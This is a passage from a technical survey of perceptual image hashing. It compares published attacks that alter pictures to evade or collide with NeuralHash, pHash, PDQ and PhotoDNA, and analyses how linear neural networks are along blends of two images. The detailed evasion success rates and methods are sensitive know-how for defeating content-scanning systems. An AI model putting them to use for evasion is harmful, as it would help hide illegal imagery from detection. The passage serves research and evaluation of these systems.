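| Enlarged by half | 0.3 | 74% | 71% |
| JPEG compression at 30% quality | 0.8 | 49% | 45% |
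| Watermark in one corner | 5.3 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| 5% cropped from each side | 5.8 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Black border added | 7.3 | 0.4% | 0.05% |

The formula works well for slight changes but is far too pessimistic for larger ones. A watermark may barely change one photograph's code and badly disrupt another's, which the average doesn't show. If the effect of blending varies in the same way, some pictures will withstand more blending than the table of blends predicts, and the 80% is probably a little high.

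The column for ten flips shows how much depends on the matching rule. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) studied whether someone could use a scanning system to watch particular places. Its experiments let matching NeuralHash codes differ by up to 10%, so a picture needs ten flipped bits to escape. For an even chance of that, a quarter of the blend has to come from the second picture, and the mixture is obvious to anyone who looks at it.

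Tolerance also causes false matches. Hooda and colleagues put the rate at about 1% of harmless pictures for a list of 100,000 codes. At that rate, a library of 3,000 photographs would produce about 30 false matches, the number at which Apple initially expected to start opening an account's vouchers.

### What is linear here?

Bhatia and Meng write that NeuralHash is "approximately linear in its inputs". That could mean that the similarity curve is nearly straight, that the features blend nearly linearly, or that the network as a whole is close to a linear function. Their measurements show that the curve is nearly straight for the pairs they tested.

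Linear blending of the features would explain this curve, but it isn't the only possible explanation. If the feature vector instead turned from $z_0$ to $z_1$ by an angle proportional to the blend, the expected similarity would follow a straight line. Linear blending gives the shallow S because the angle changes fastest in the middle of the blend. So if more precise measurements showed an even straighter curve, that would count against exactly linear features.

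The codes allow a stricter test. If the features blend linearly, so does each of the 96 sums that determine the bits. A sum with the same sign for both originals then keeps that sign in every mixture. Bits on which the originals agree would therefore never change during the blend, and each of the others would flip exactly once. At every point, the mixture's distances from the two originals, counted in bits, would add up to the distance between the originals. A larger total would show that the features don't blend linearly, but an equal total wouldn't prove that they do, because the steadily turning vector would also produce one.

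To settle the question, researchers would need to look at the 128 features before the random cuts turn them into bits. For many pairs of photographs, they could measure the angle between $z(\alpha)$, the features of the mixture, and $z_1$ at each step, and compare it with the angle that linear blending predicts from the two original vectors. They should also measure how far $z(\alpha)$ is from the plane of $z_1$ and $z_0$, since a path that left the plane would pass closer to some surfaces and cross others that linear blending would miss. Angles alone would miss changes in length, which don't affect the hash. The size of $z(\alpha) - \alpha z_1 - (1-\alpha)z_0$, divided by the distance between $z_1$ and $z_0$, would capture every departure from linear blending, including changes in length. Bhatia and Meng worked with the codes and report none of these measurements.

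Even if features were perfectly linear between pairs of photographs, the network as a whole could still be nonlinear. A linear network follows the same rule for every set of pictures and every choice of weights, including very small changes and mixtures with no recognizable content. Bhatia and Meng's other attacks rely on mixtures of hundreds of photographs, and blends of two provide little evidence about how those behave. In the toy model, an even mixture of two pictures has an expected similarity of 0.75 to each of them. This falls to 0.60 for ten pictures and to 0.52, barely above chance, for 250.

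### Does a black-box attack show a deeper flaw?

Bhatia and Meng argue that an attack that works without gradients points to a structural flaw in NeuralHash. They call this "a much stronger statement than the white-box case". Researchers generally accept that gradient attacks work on any neural network, so we learn little about NeuralHash in particular when one succeeds.

This is unconvincing for evasion. Every useful hash changes its code somewhere along the blend from one picture to another, and anyone who can compute codes can find these boundaries by trying mixtures. The distance to a boundary matters, and gradient attacks find much nearer boundaries than blending does. An attacker who has the parameters can also carry out any black-box attack, so black-box success shows that more people can attack. That would matter a great deal for a hash kept on a company's servers, but it mattered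 much less for Apple's plan, in which the hash ran on the user's device.

A matcher that tolerates a few differing bits would stop most faint blends but not the gradient attack, so the gradient attack exposes a weakness that is harder to fix. Struppek and colleagues repeated their gradient attack while requiring more and more bits to change. It succeeded on every picture at every level they tried, and the mean SSIM was still 0.96 when more than half the bits had to flip. In the toy model, by contrast, a blend flips half of the original's bits only when nothing of the original is left.

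Bhatia and Meng's argument about privacy is stronger. Because similarity changes gradually, anyone who obtains two codes can estimate how alike the features of the two pictures are. Charikar proposed random cuts as a way to compare objects using only short codes, so the leak comes from Apple's choice of method and would remain if the network were trained better. Apple's exact matching didn't need these degrees of similarity, but a matcher that tolerates differing bits does, so it can't avoid leaking some of this information.

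## Do other image hashes share the weakness?

NeuralHash takes its features from a trained network, so the only way to find out how linearly they blend is to measure it. Many other hashes use fixed formulas designed by people, and those formulas show that several of the hashes are exactly linear up to the step that produces the bits.

### Hashes with a fixed formula

pHash, a 64-bit hash popular with security researchers, turns a picture grey, blurs it and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and gives the strength of each. pHash keeps 64 of the broader patterns and sets a bit to 1 where a pattern's strength is above the median. Meta's PDQ works in much the same way but keeps 256 patterns. Two simpler hashes do without the DCT: aHash compares each pixel of a tiny grey picture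 with the average, and dHash compares it with its neighbour.

Greying, blurring, shrinking and the DCT all compute weighted sums of pixel values. The strengths for a blend are therefore the same blend of the two pictures' strengths, apart from rounding. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2022), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, included a version of pHash that skips the bits and compares the strengths directly, by straight-line distance. If $A$ stands for all the linear steps together, then

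$$\|A(\alpha x + (1-\alpha)x_0) - Ax\| = (1-\alpha)\,\|Ax_0 - Ax\|.$$

The distance from the original grows in exact proportion to the second picture's share, whereas the line for NeuralHash was only nearly straight.

Turning strengths into bits complicates this. In aHash and dHash, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum, so only the bits on which two pictures differ can flip during a blend, as in the stricter test for NeuralHash. pHash and PDQ compare each strength with the median, which is not a weighted sum, so a bit on which the pictures agree can also flip. Suppose a hash has five strengths, (1, 10, 0, 0, 0) in one picture and (1, 0, 10, 0, 0) in another. The median is 0 in both, so the first bit is 1. In an even blend, the strengths are (1, 5, 5, 0, 0) and the median is 1, so the first strength is no longer above the median and its bit becomes 0.

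If the strengths behave like independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and the two pictures have similar contrast, the arctangent formula from the toy model of NeuralHash applies here too, and the similarity curve should be the same shallow S. Blending with plain grey is an exception, because it shrinks all the strengths and their median together and so doesn't change the bits.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of Bhatia and Meng's measurement on another hash, so this prediction is untested. For PDQ, it implies that a blend would need about 28% of the second picture to change 30 of the 256 bits, and about 54% to change 70. PhotoDNA is harder to predict because it is piecewise linear, according to *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026), and a blend of two photographs may cross many linear regions.

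### The smallest change that escapes

Jain and colleagues used the DCT's linearity to work out how small an evading change can be. The DCT preserves lengths. It acts like a rotation of the axes in the 1,024-dimensional space of small grey pictures, after which pHash discards most of the coordinates. Discarding coordinates can shorten a change but never lengthen it, so for any change $\delta$ to the small picture,

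$$\|A\delta\| \leq \|\delta\|.$$

The two sides are equal when the change consists only of patterns that the hash keeps. If the matcher tolerates a distance of up to $T$, a change must be longer than $T$ to avoid a match, and one only slightly longer can be enough.

A camera with two pixels shows why. Rotating the axes of its image space gives one coordinate equal to the sum of the pixels divided by √2 and another equal to their difference divided by √2. If the hash keeps only the first coordinate, brightening both pixels by 0.1 moves the image and its code by the same distance, 0.141. Brightening one pixel and darkening the other by 0.1 moves the image just as far but leaves the code unchanged.

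The loosest tolerance that Jain and colleagues tried was $T = 1.6$. Spread over 1,024 pixels, this is a root-mean-square (RMS) change of 1.6/32 = 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness levels. Their attacks on full-size pictures at this tolerance needed RMS changes of 0.050 to 0.077. The ideal change isn't always possible, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. The result also doesn't carry over exactly to bits, where the size of the change depends on how close each strength was to the median.

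An attacker who sees only the output is at surprisingly little disadvantage. In a test on 1,000 small pictures, the black-box attack stayed within twice the theoretical minimum 96% of the time.

The same inequality gives the defender a certified radius, below which no change to the small picture can evade the matcher. But at $T = 1.6$, with a list of 100,000, the matcher would wrongly flag 14.8% of harmless pictures. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues seek comparable guarantees for hashes through training.

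### What a looser match costs

Jain and colleagues attacked aHash, dHash, PDQ, and pHash with and without its final step. For each hash, they altered 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, and tried four thresholds. The attacker could see the hash code of any picture but didn't know the formula that produced it. Every attack succeeded except one against aHash.

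They then estimated how many harmless pictures a service would flag at each threshold. The estimates assume a list of 100,000 pictures and the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared daily in 2017:

| Hash | Bits allowed to differ | Share of the code | Harmless pictures flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | 2 | 3% | 5 million |
| pHash | 6 | 9% | 7 million |
| pHash | 10 | 16% | 108 million |
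| pHash | 14 | 22% | 3.3 billion |
| PDQ | 30 | 12% | 5 million |
| PDQ | 70 | 27% | 7 million |
| PDQ | 85 | 33% | 135 million |
| PDQ | 90 | 35% | 1.6 billion |

The lowest false-match rates are probably too high. Unrelated 256-bit codes should almost never come within 30 bits of each other by chance, yet PDQ and pHash both have a false-match rate of about 0.1% at their strictest thresholds. Duplicate images in ImageNet would explain this, and Jain and colleagues assumed there were none. Duplicates hardly matter at looser thresholds, where raising PDQ's threshold from 70 to 90 bits multiplies the false matches by more than 200.

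Even at the loosest thresholds, an RMS change of 0.10 or less was enough to evade PDQ for 73% of pictures and pHash for 84%. A change of 0.10 is about 25 brightness levels and could easily show on a clear sky, although Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible.

A learned hash blocked no more attacks. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Is Not Robust to Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Wong, Jain and colleagues at Imperial College London (2022) attacked a network that had won a Facebook competition for recognising copied images. They converted its features to 256 bits with the kind of cuts that NeuralHash uses. All 100 attacks succeeded at each of three thresholds. At the strictest, which would flag 1% of harmless pictures when checked against a list of a million, 73% of the altered pictures differed from their originals by less than 0.1. At the loosest, which would flag 20%, 43%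 did. It is unfair to compare these changes with the smaller-looking ones that PDQ required, because the attack on the learned hash allowed big changes from the start to save time.

### Search engines

In *It's Not What It Looks Like*, Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021) tested whether an altered picture could still lead a search system to its original. They set each hash's tolerance, the share of bits that can differ in a match, to limit the number of irrelevant results from a database of 1.28 million pictures. The tolerance was 20% for pHash and 14% for Blockhash, which compares blocks of the picture. Alterations that aimed to change 10 of pHash's 64 bits never hid the original, but those that aimed to change 20 hid it for all 50 ImageNet pictures and for 94% of 50 faces.

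Some of these alterations also worked against hashes they were not designed for. The basic attack on pHash hid the original from 32% of Blockhash searches and 66% of wHash searches. Versions designed to transfer to other hashes hid it from 64% to 90% of searches across four of them.

Hao and colleagues also altered 50 face photographs using only their own copy of pHash and submitted them to four commercial search engines:

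| Search engine | Correct match in the top ten, original picture | Correct match in the top ten, altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |

They count Bing as a 100% success, but Bing had failed to find two-thirds of the unaltered pictures. The engines' methods are secret and may involve more than hashing, so the results measure each service's overall performance.

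### Why do studies disagree about robustness?

Madden and colleagues, by contrast, consider PDQ and NeuralHash robust against realistic black-box attacks. The next table compares their best results with the others. Every attacker in it could see the full hash codes but not the hash function's internals. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. It is 0 for identical pictures, and Hao and colleagues regard pictures with values around 0.1 as still similar.

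| Study | Hash | Bits that had to change | Pictures | Success | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | PDQ | over 35% | 10,000 | 100% | RMS up to 0.10 for 73% |
| Hao and colleagues | pHash | over 20% | 100 | 97% | mean LPIPS 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Hao and colleagues | Blockhash | over 14% | 100 | 100% | mean LPIPS 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA | 30% | 100 | 92% | RMS below 0.1 |
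| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | 30% | 100 | 28% | RMS below 0.1 |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | 30% | 100 | 1% | RMS below 0.1 |

The two studies can be compared directly on PDQ. With the change limited to about 0.1, Jain and colleagues succeeded on 73% of pictures and Madden and colleagues on 1%. Madden and colleagues quote the 73% as the result for a 30% change in the code, but it is for the harder 35% threshold, so the real gap is wider. Their complaint about earlier work doesn't apply to Jain and colleagues, who report results for both distortion and thresholds.

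The main remaining difference is the number of queries. Madden and colleagues allowed 5,000 per picture, while Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million, though most pictures needed only a few per cent of that. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Adversarial Security of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms*, the first version of their paper, explain that Jain's team had PDQ's source code and could compute codes much faster. Madden's team had slower software, which partly explains the limit of 5,000.

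They attribute the robustness to random variation in the bits. A very slight change to a picture often flips no bits, and a larger one flips some bits roughly at random, so a few queries give a poor estimate of the best direction. But an attacker can cut the random error to a tenth by averaging over a hundred times as many queries, so the variation means an attack needs more queries but doesn't prevent it.

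The realistic query budget depends on where the hash runs. If it runs on the user's device, queries take only computing time, and the results of Jain and colleagues are more relevant. If it runs on a company's server, each query is an upload that the company can log, and even 5,000 queries for one picture would be conspicuous.

The 92% for PhotoDNA is harder to interpret. PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits encode 144 numbers of eight bits each. When one of these numbers goes from 127 to 128, all eight bits flip, although the value has risen by only one. Adding up the differences between the numbers would show little change, but Madden and colleagues counted the bits that differed. One routine edit changed at least 10% of PhotoDNA's bits in 99% of their pictures, compared with 27% of pictures for PDQ and 22% for NeuralHash. The same percentage of changed bits may therefore be easier to reach with PhotoDNA.

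The choice of distortion measure also matters. Another ordinary edit that leaves pictures recognisable changed at least 30% of the bits in 96% to 100% of pictures for all three hashes. Madden and colleagues tested such edits separately, without the RMS limit. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) tests a defence on eight hashes and applies the same three distortion limits to all of them.

### Matching another picture's code

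In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) used full access to learned and hand-designed hashes to produce exact collisions for nearly every pair of pictures. Deryck and colleagues also produced collisions for PhotoDNA, after describing a function that matched its outputs on a large set of test images. Their success rates for collisions and evasion were at or close to 100%.

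Black-box results vary much more. In *Squint Hard Enough*, Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) took 30 pairs of ImageNet photographs and tried to bring one picture's code within matching distance of the other's. They succeeded on all 30 pairs with PDQ and on 17 with PhotoDNA, and variants of the method reached up to 90% on PhotoDNA. Madden and colleagues failed with all three of their hashes.

Prokos and colleagues chose the loosest thresholds that gave no false matches among 157 photographs. For PDQ, this meant two codes could differ in up to 90 bits and still match. Jain and colleagues estimated that at this setting more than a third of harmless pictures would match something on a list of 100,000. Checking one picture against such a list takes 100,000 comparisons, whereas the 157 photographs form only 12,246 pairs. Madden and colleagues required codes to agree on more than 90% of their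 bits and limited the RMS change to 0.1. They calculated that the near-collisions found by Prokos and colleagues had taken 600,000 queries and an RMS change of 0.42 for PDQ, and 2 million queries and an RMS change of 0.19 for PhotoDNA. Prokos and colleagues could also produce exact PDQ collisions, but only with heavy visible noise.

The number of queries an attack needs may be falling. Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms*, used a language model to guide the search for better attack programs. The programs saw only the codes and counted a picture as a success if its code came within a set Hamming distance of the target's. On 30 ImageNet pairs, the programs matched or beat the success rates of earlier black-box attacks on pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, with far fewer queries and less distortion.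 A score combining success, queries and distortion improved on the best starting program by 41% for NeuralHash, 38% for PDQ, 34% for pHash and 8% for PhotoDNA, so these percentages are not gains in success rate. With 30 pairs, a success rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

Some unrelated pictures have the same or nearly the same hash without any attack. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several NeuralHash collisions between different faces after about 65,000 hash evaluations, whereas finding a collision among random 96-bit codes should take about $2^{48}$. They also found natural near-collisions in PhotoDNA.

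### Longer codes reveal more

Madden and colleagues reconstructed images more accurately from the longer codes of PhotoDNA and PDQ than from NeuralHash codes. For faces, mean SSIM was 0.57 with PhotoDNA, 0.44 with PDQ and 0.29 with NeuralHash. For varied photographs, it was 0.41, 0.26 and 0.14. The first version of their paper concluded that all three hashes leak significant information, while the later one concluded that they protect privacy well enough. The figures for faces are the same in both, but the later version added the varied photographs and stressed that the reconstructed faces were unrecognisable. Deryck and colleagues recovered rough shapes from PhotoDNA codes, and say this disproves its designer's claim that the hash is irreversible. Jain and colleagues suggest that longer codes might let a service match more loosely without so many false alarms, but warn that they would also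 encode more about each user's pictures.

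## How close to linear is an image network between two images?

The hand-designed hashes are linear until their last steps. A neural network can't be, because a chain of purely linear layers can do no more than a single layer. Many image networks are instead made of exactly linear pieces that meet at bends. How straight their output is between two photographs depends on how often and how sharply it bends, and counting the pieces measures only how often.

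### Why ReLU networks are piecewise linear

Most layers of an image network compute weighted sums of their inputs and add constants. Between these layers are simple nonlinear functions. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0).$$

It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Each ReLU in the network copies a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. Both operations are linear, so as long as no ReLU's input changes sign, the network's output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values. Pictures with the same pattern of signs form a linear region, where the gradient is constant. At the border of a region, a ReLU switches on or off and the weights change abruptly, but the output doesn't jump. Max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small window, also fits this description, because its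 formula changes only when a different number becomes the largest.

All this applies to a classifier's scores. The softmax function, which usually turns the scores into probabilities, is curved.

### Finding every bend on a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, showed how to find every point on a line at which a network's formula changes. Their algorithm, ExactLine, takes two inputs and follows the blend from one to the other through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the input to the $i$th ReLU of the first layer is $Q_i$ at the start of the line and $R_i$ at the end. In between it is $Q_i + \alpha(R_i - Q_i)$, which is zero at

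$$\alpha = -\frac{Q_i}{R_i - Q_i}.$$

If this value lies between 0 and 1, ExactLine splits the line there. Within each piece, the layer's output also follows a straight line, so the algorithm can treat each piece as a new line and repeat the procedure at the next layer. Linear functions preserve proportions, so a split a third of the way along a piece at a later layer is also a third of the way along that piece in the original input.

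Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a tiny network that assesses loan applicants. Its inputs are age in years and income in thousands of dollars, and its outputs are an approval score and an extra premium:

$$\text{score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(-1.7 \times \text{age} + \text{income} + 3)$$

$$\text{premium} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 \times \text{age} - 1.3 \times \text{income} + 3)$$

An applicant is 20 years old, earns $30,000 and expects that to rise steadily to $50,000 at age 30. The input to the first ReLU goes from −1 to 2, so it passes zero a third of the way along. The input to the second goes from 4 to −2, so it passes zero two thirds of the way along.

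| α | Age | Income | Score | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | 0 |

The line has three pieces. Only the premium changes in the first, both outputs change in the second, and only the score changes in the third.

A second layer would add more splits. Suppose it computed ReLU(score − premium). On the middle piece, score − premium rises from −2 to 1, so it crosses zero two thirds of the way along, at α = 5/9. ExactLine would now list four pieces, although the split at α = 1/3 is unnecessary because the final output is zero on both sides of it. Such splits are easy to remove, and Sotoudeh and Thakur say they are unusual in real networks.

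Restricting the problem to a line makes it manageable. A layer of 100 ReLUs has up to $2^{100}$ patterns of signs, but a straight line through its input space can switch each ReLU only once, so it crosses at most 100 borders. With $l$ layers of $d$ ReLUs, the line can be divided into up to the order of $d^l$ pieces. In practice, most ReLUs never switch along the line. ExactLine took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but over an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max pooling.

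An exact method can find narrow features that sampling misses. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions and found a stretch of "strong left" within a longer stretch of "weak left" that evenly spaced samples had skipped. A blending curve like Bhatia and Meng's, which connects a limited number of mixtures, could also miss such features.

### Thousands of pieces

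A piecewise linear function is not always close to linear. The function $|t|$ has only two pieces between −1 and 1, but it falls to 0 in the middle, while the straight line joining its endpoints stays at 1. Conversely, $t + 0.01t^2$ has no straight piece, but between 0 and 1 it stays within 0.0025 of a straight line.

NeuralHash may not be exactly piecewise linear. Apple based it on MobileNetV3, whose standard design includes an activation function with a parabolic section. If Apple kept that function, something other than exact piecewise linearity must explain NeuralHash's nearly straight similarity curve.

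Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Each line ran from a black image to a test image. Their purpose was to compute integrated gradients, a method of dividing the credit for a prediction among the pixels. The credit for pixel value $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

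where $F$ is the network's output, $x$ the picture and $x'$ the black image. In words, it is the average gradient along the line, multiplied by the change in the pixel value. ExactLine gives the integral exactly, because the gradient is constant within each piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur then checked how many evenly spaced samples would have come within 5% of the exact answer, using the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring samples with straight lines:

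| Network | Exact pieces | Samples needed | Pieces per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 92 | 28 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 92 | 39 |
| Large | 14,065 | 223 | 63 |

The first two columns of figures are averages over images, and the sample counts exclude images that needed more than 1,000.

Since one sample can represent dozens of pieces, most of the bends must be slight or cancel out, but the output can still be far from straight. For example, an output equal to $\alpha^{10}$ stays below 0.11 until α = 0.8 and then rises to 1, yet the trapezoid rule with 100 intervals gives the integral of its gradient to within 0.1%. One sample would be enough if the gradient were constant, but these networks needed about 90 to 220, so their gradients vary considerably along the line.

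Even so, the output may be closer to linear than the gradients suggest, because errors in the credit given to different pixels can cancel. Practitioners usually add samples until the credits sum to the change in the output. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the individual credits were then still wrong by 24% to 45% on average.

These lines also differ from a blend of two photographs. Moving from black to a picture only brightens the picture, so the same objects are visible all the way, whereas the images partway between a church and a French horn show both at once. The counts don't show how many pieces such a blend would cross.

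### The 2014 trace

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published an early plot of a network's scores along a line in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, and one handwritten 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. They changed every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increased the network's error, and plotted the scores for all ten digits against ε. They described the scores as "conspicuously piecewise linear" and found that wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε.

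A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the plot's contribution was to show long stretches that looked straight. Some of that straightness is inevitable, because a line crosses only a finite number of the network's linear regions and the scores are straight beyond the last border. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the line well past anything that looked like a digit, into what they called rubbish inputs. The scores are not guaranteed to be straight between two photographs.

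The plot also covers only one digit, one direction and one network. Goodfellow and colleagues expected networks in general to be nearly linear because designers choose units such as ReLU and maxout to keep them that way, which makes them easier to train. They blamed this linearity for adversarial examples, and Sotoudeh and Thakur later tested that explanation with ExactLine.

### Training on blended images

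Ordinary training uses real pictures, so it doesn't specify what a network should do between them. In 2017 Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on blends as well. Mixup takes two training pictures at random and blends both the pictures and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

For a blend of 70% church and 30% French horn, the correct answer is a probability of 0.7 for "church" and 0.3 for "French horn", so the network has the lowest error when its probabilities change in proportion to the blend. The share λ is random, and the settings that worked best on ImageNet mostly produce faint blends. With the setting for ResNet-50, a widely used network, about two thirds of the blends contain at least 90% of one picture.

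If a network's probabilities change linearly between two images, its scores must change nonlinearly. With two classes, softmax gives a probability of λ when the gap between the scores is $\ln(\lambda/(1-\lambda))$. This gap is 0 for an even blend, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, so it changes fastest near the original images. A network that met mixup's target perfectly would switch labels exactly halfway between the two images, so its near-linearity would protect it against blends that contain only a little of the second image.

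Zhang, Cisse and colleagues compared a network trained with mixup to one trained without it, using blends of CIFAR-10 pictures. The mixup network had smaller gradients and made fewer "misses", in which the network gives a label that belongs to neither picture. Neither result proves that its output was closer to linear, because smaller gradients show that the output changes more slowly, and even a perfectly linear network can miss. Suppose a linear network's scores for church, horn and gas pump are 10, 0 and 6 for one picture and 0, 10 and 6 for the other. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so the network labels the blend "gas pump".

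Mixup improves accuracy. In the longer of two training runs, it reduced the ImageNet error of ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.1%. But *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reports that on many datasets, performance declines after very long mixup training. The blended labels can also contradict the real ones. If a picture of a church lies on the line between two pictures of horns, mixup labels the church picture "horn". *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) constructs an example in which mixup fails to minimise the error on the original data.

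### Does mixup make networks more robust?

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reported that mixup made networks more robust to adversarial examples. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (2020), Zhang, Deng and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation. They showed that the mixup loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is approximately the ordinary loss plus terms that depend on the network's first and second derivatives. Reducing the mixup loss therefore tends to limit how fast the output changes around each training picture.

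The clearest result is for logistic regression, which turns a single weighted sum into a probability. When the model classifies all its training data correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under the worst input change of a certain size, so lowering the first limits the second. The argument also extends to ReLU networks with max pooling.

This result covers only small changes to a picture. If λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bound is at most a third of the length of the picture's vector times the cosine of the angle between the picture and the weights. This cosine can be close to zero in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result also isn't a certified radius, because it compares approximate average losses and doesn't guarantee the label of any individual picture.

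In an experiment on photographs of house numbers, a network trained with mixup was much more accurate than an ordinary one against attacks that take a single step along the gradient. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expected mixup to protect mainly against small, single-step attacks, and left multi-step attacks, which recompute the gradient at each step, to future work. An attacker who can compute gradients has no reason to stop after one step, so the result is limited evidence of security.

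### Current networks at close range

Many newer image networks, such as vision transformers, have no linear regions. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and combines information from them using weights that depend on the picture. It also commonly uses GELU, a function similar to ReLU but curved around zero. ExactLine therefore can't divide the line between two images into pieces on which such a network is exactly linear, so the only option is to measure how close to linear the network is.

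In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (November 2026) measured how much an image can change before its gradient no longer accurately predicts the change in a network's output. They tested seven image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a feature vector, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they computed the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. They then added increasingly strong random noise and compared the actual change in the features with the Jacobian's prediction. They recorded the noise level at which the prediction was first off by more than 10%, in either the squared size of the change or its direction.

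The median change at which the prediction failed ranged across the encoders from 0.05 brightness levels for CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions, to 0.31 for Meta's DINOv2. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers causes an error of about 0.29 levels, so for most of these networks the prediction typically fails at a change smaller than the rounding error already in the picture. Coarse, smooth noise gave much the same result as fine noise.

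Training matters more than the choice of activation function. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, while the other two networks below use GELU:

| Network | Median before training | Median after training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 levels | 0.15 levels |
| ConvNeXt-T | 13.2 levels | 0.12 levels |
| ViT-S/16 | 6.9 levels | 0.16 levels |

Before training, the two GELU networks stayed close to their linear predictions over a much longer distance than ResNet-50 did. After training, all three stayed close over nearly the same short distance. A ReLU network is exactly linear inside each region, but this is of little practical use if a change too small to see moves the image into another region.

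Even a faint blend is a large change by these standards. If two photographs differ by 80 levels on average (RMS), a change of 0.15 levels is equivalent to blending in 0.2% of the second photograph. In the toy model of NeuralHash, half of all pairs needed a blend of about 2% to change the code, roughly ten times as much. The comparison is rough because Szymkowiak and colleagues added noise instead of blending photographs.

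### Local and large-scale linearity

It may seem that these results contradict the nearly straight curve for NeuralHash, but they concern a different property. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether the gradient at one picture predicts the features of its neighbours. Bhatia and Meng's curve shows whether the values at the two ends of a blend predict the values in between. A function can fail the first test and pass the second. Consider

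$$f(\alpha) = \alpha + 0.001\sin(10{,}000\,\alpha).$$

At α = 0 the function's slope is 11, so the gradient there predicts a rise eleven times too steep and is badly wrong within a thousandth of the way to α = 1. Yet between 0 and 1 the function stays within about 0.002 of the straight line between its ends. Its ripples would mislead an attacker who estimated the gradient from tiny changes, but would barely affect one who blended in larger steps.

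At least under random noise, the encoders' features show more than small fluctuations around the linear prediction. Their mean squared change peaked at moderate noise strengths, at 1.3 times the prediction for ResNet-50 and 8 times for CLIP, then fell below the prediction as the noise grew. In six of the seven encoders, the direction of the change was also typically more than 60° from the prediction before the noise reached one brightness level.

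The distinction also helps explain a disagreement about whether adversarial training, in which networks learn from adversarial examples, makes networks more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that it does, after finding up to five times fewer linear pieces around test images in networks trained this way. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested ResNet-50 at increasing strengths of adversarial training. The squared change that the Jacobian predicted fell by a factor of about 1,700, but the prediction still failed at 0.20 to 0.23 levels. In that network, the training made the features much less sensitive to noise but didn't make the gradient reliable over a longer distance.

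### Measurements along blends of real images

The closest recent work to Bhatia and Meng's experiment is *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They blended pairs of real images, recorded the network's output along the way and fitted a polynomial to it:

$$P(\alpha) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k T_k(2\alpha - 1),$$

where $T_k$ is a standard polynomial of degree $k$, from the Chebyshev family. They summarise each curve by its effective degree, $\sum_k k|c_k|$, which gives more weight to the terms that bend most. A straight rise from 0 to 1 has an effective degree of 0.5, and a rise that follows $\alpha^2$ has 0.75.

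Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings each, and also examined versions of CLIP adapted to ImageNet. Networks with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between their accuracy on training images and on new ones. Penalising a high effective degree during training raised the small transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8% to 90.8%, compared with 88.8% when it was trained with mixup. The gain disappeared when they computed the penalty on blends of random noise instead of real images, so it seems to depend on the network's behaviour between real images.

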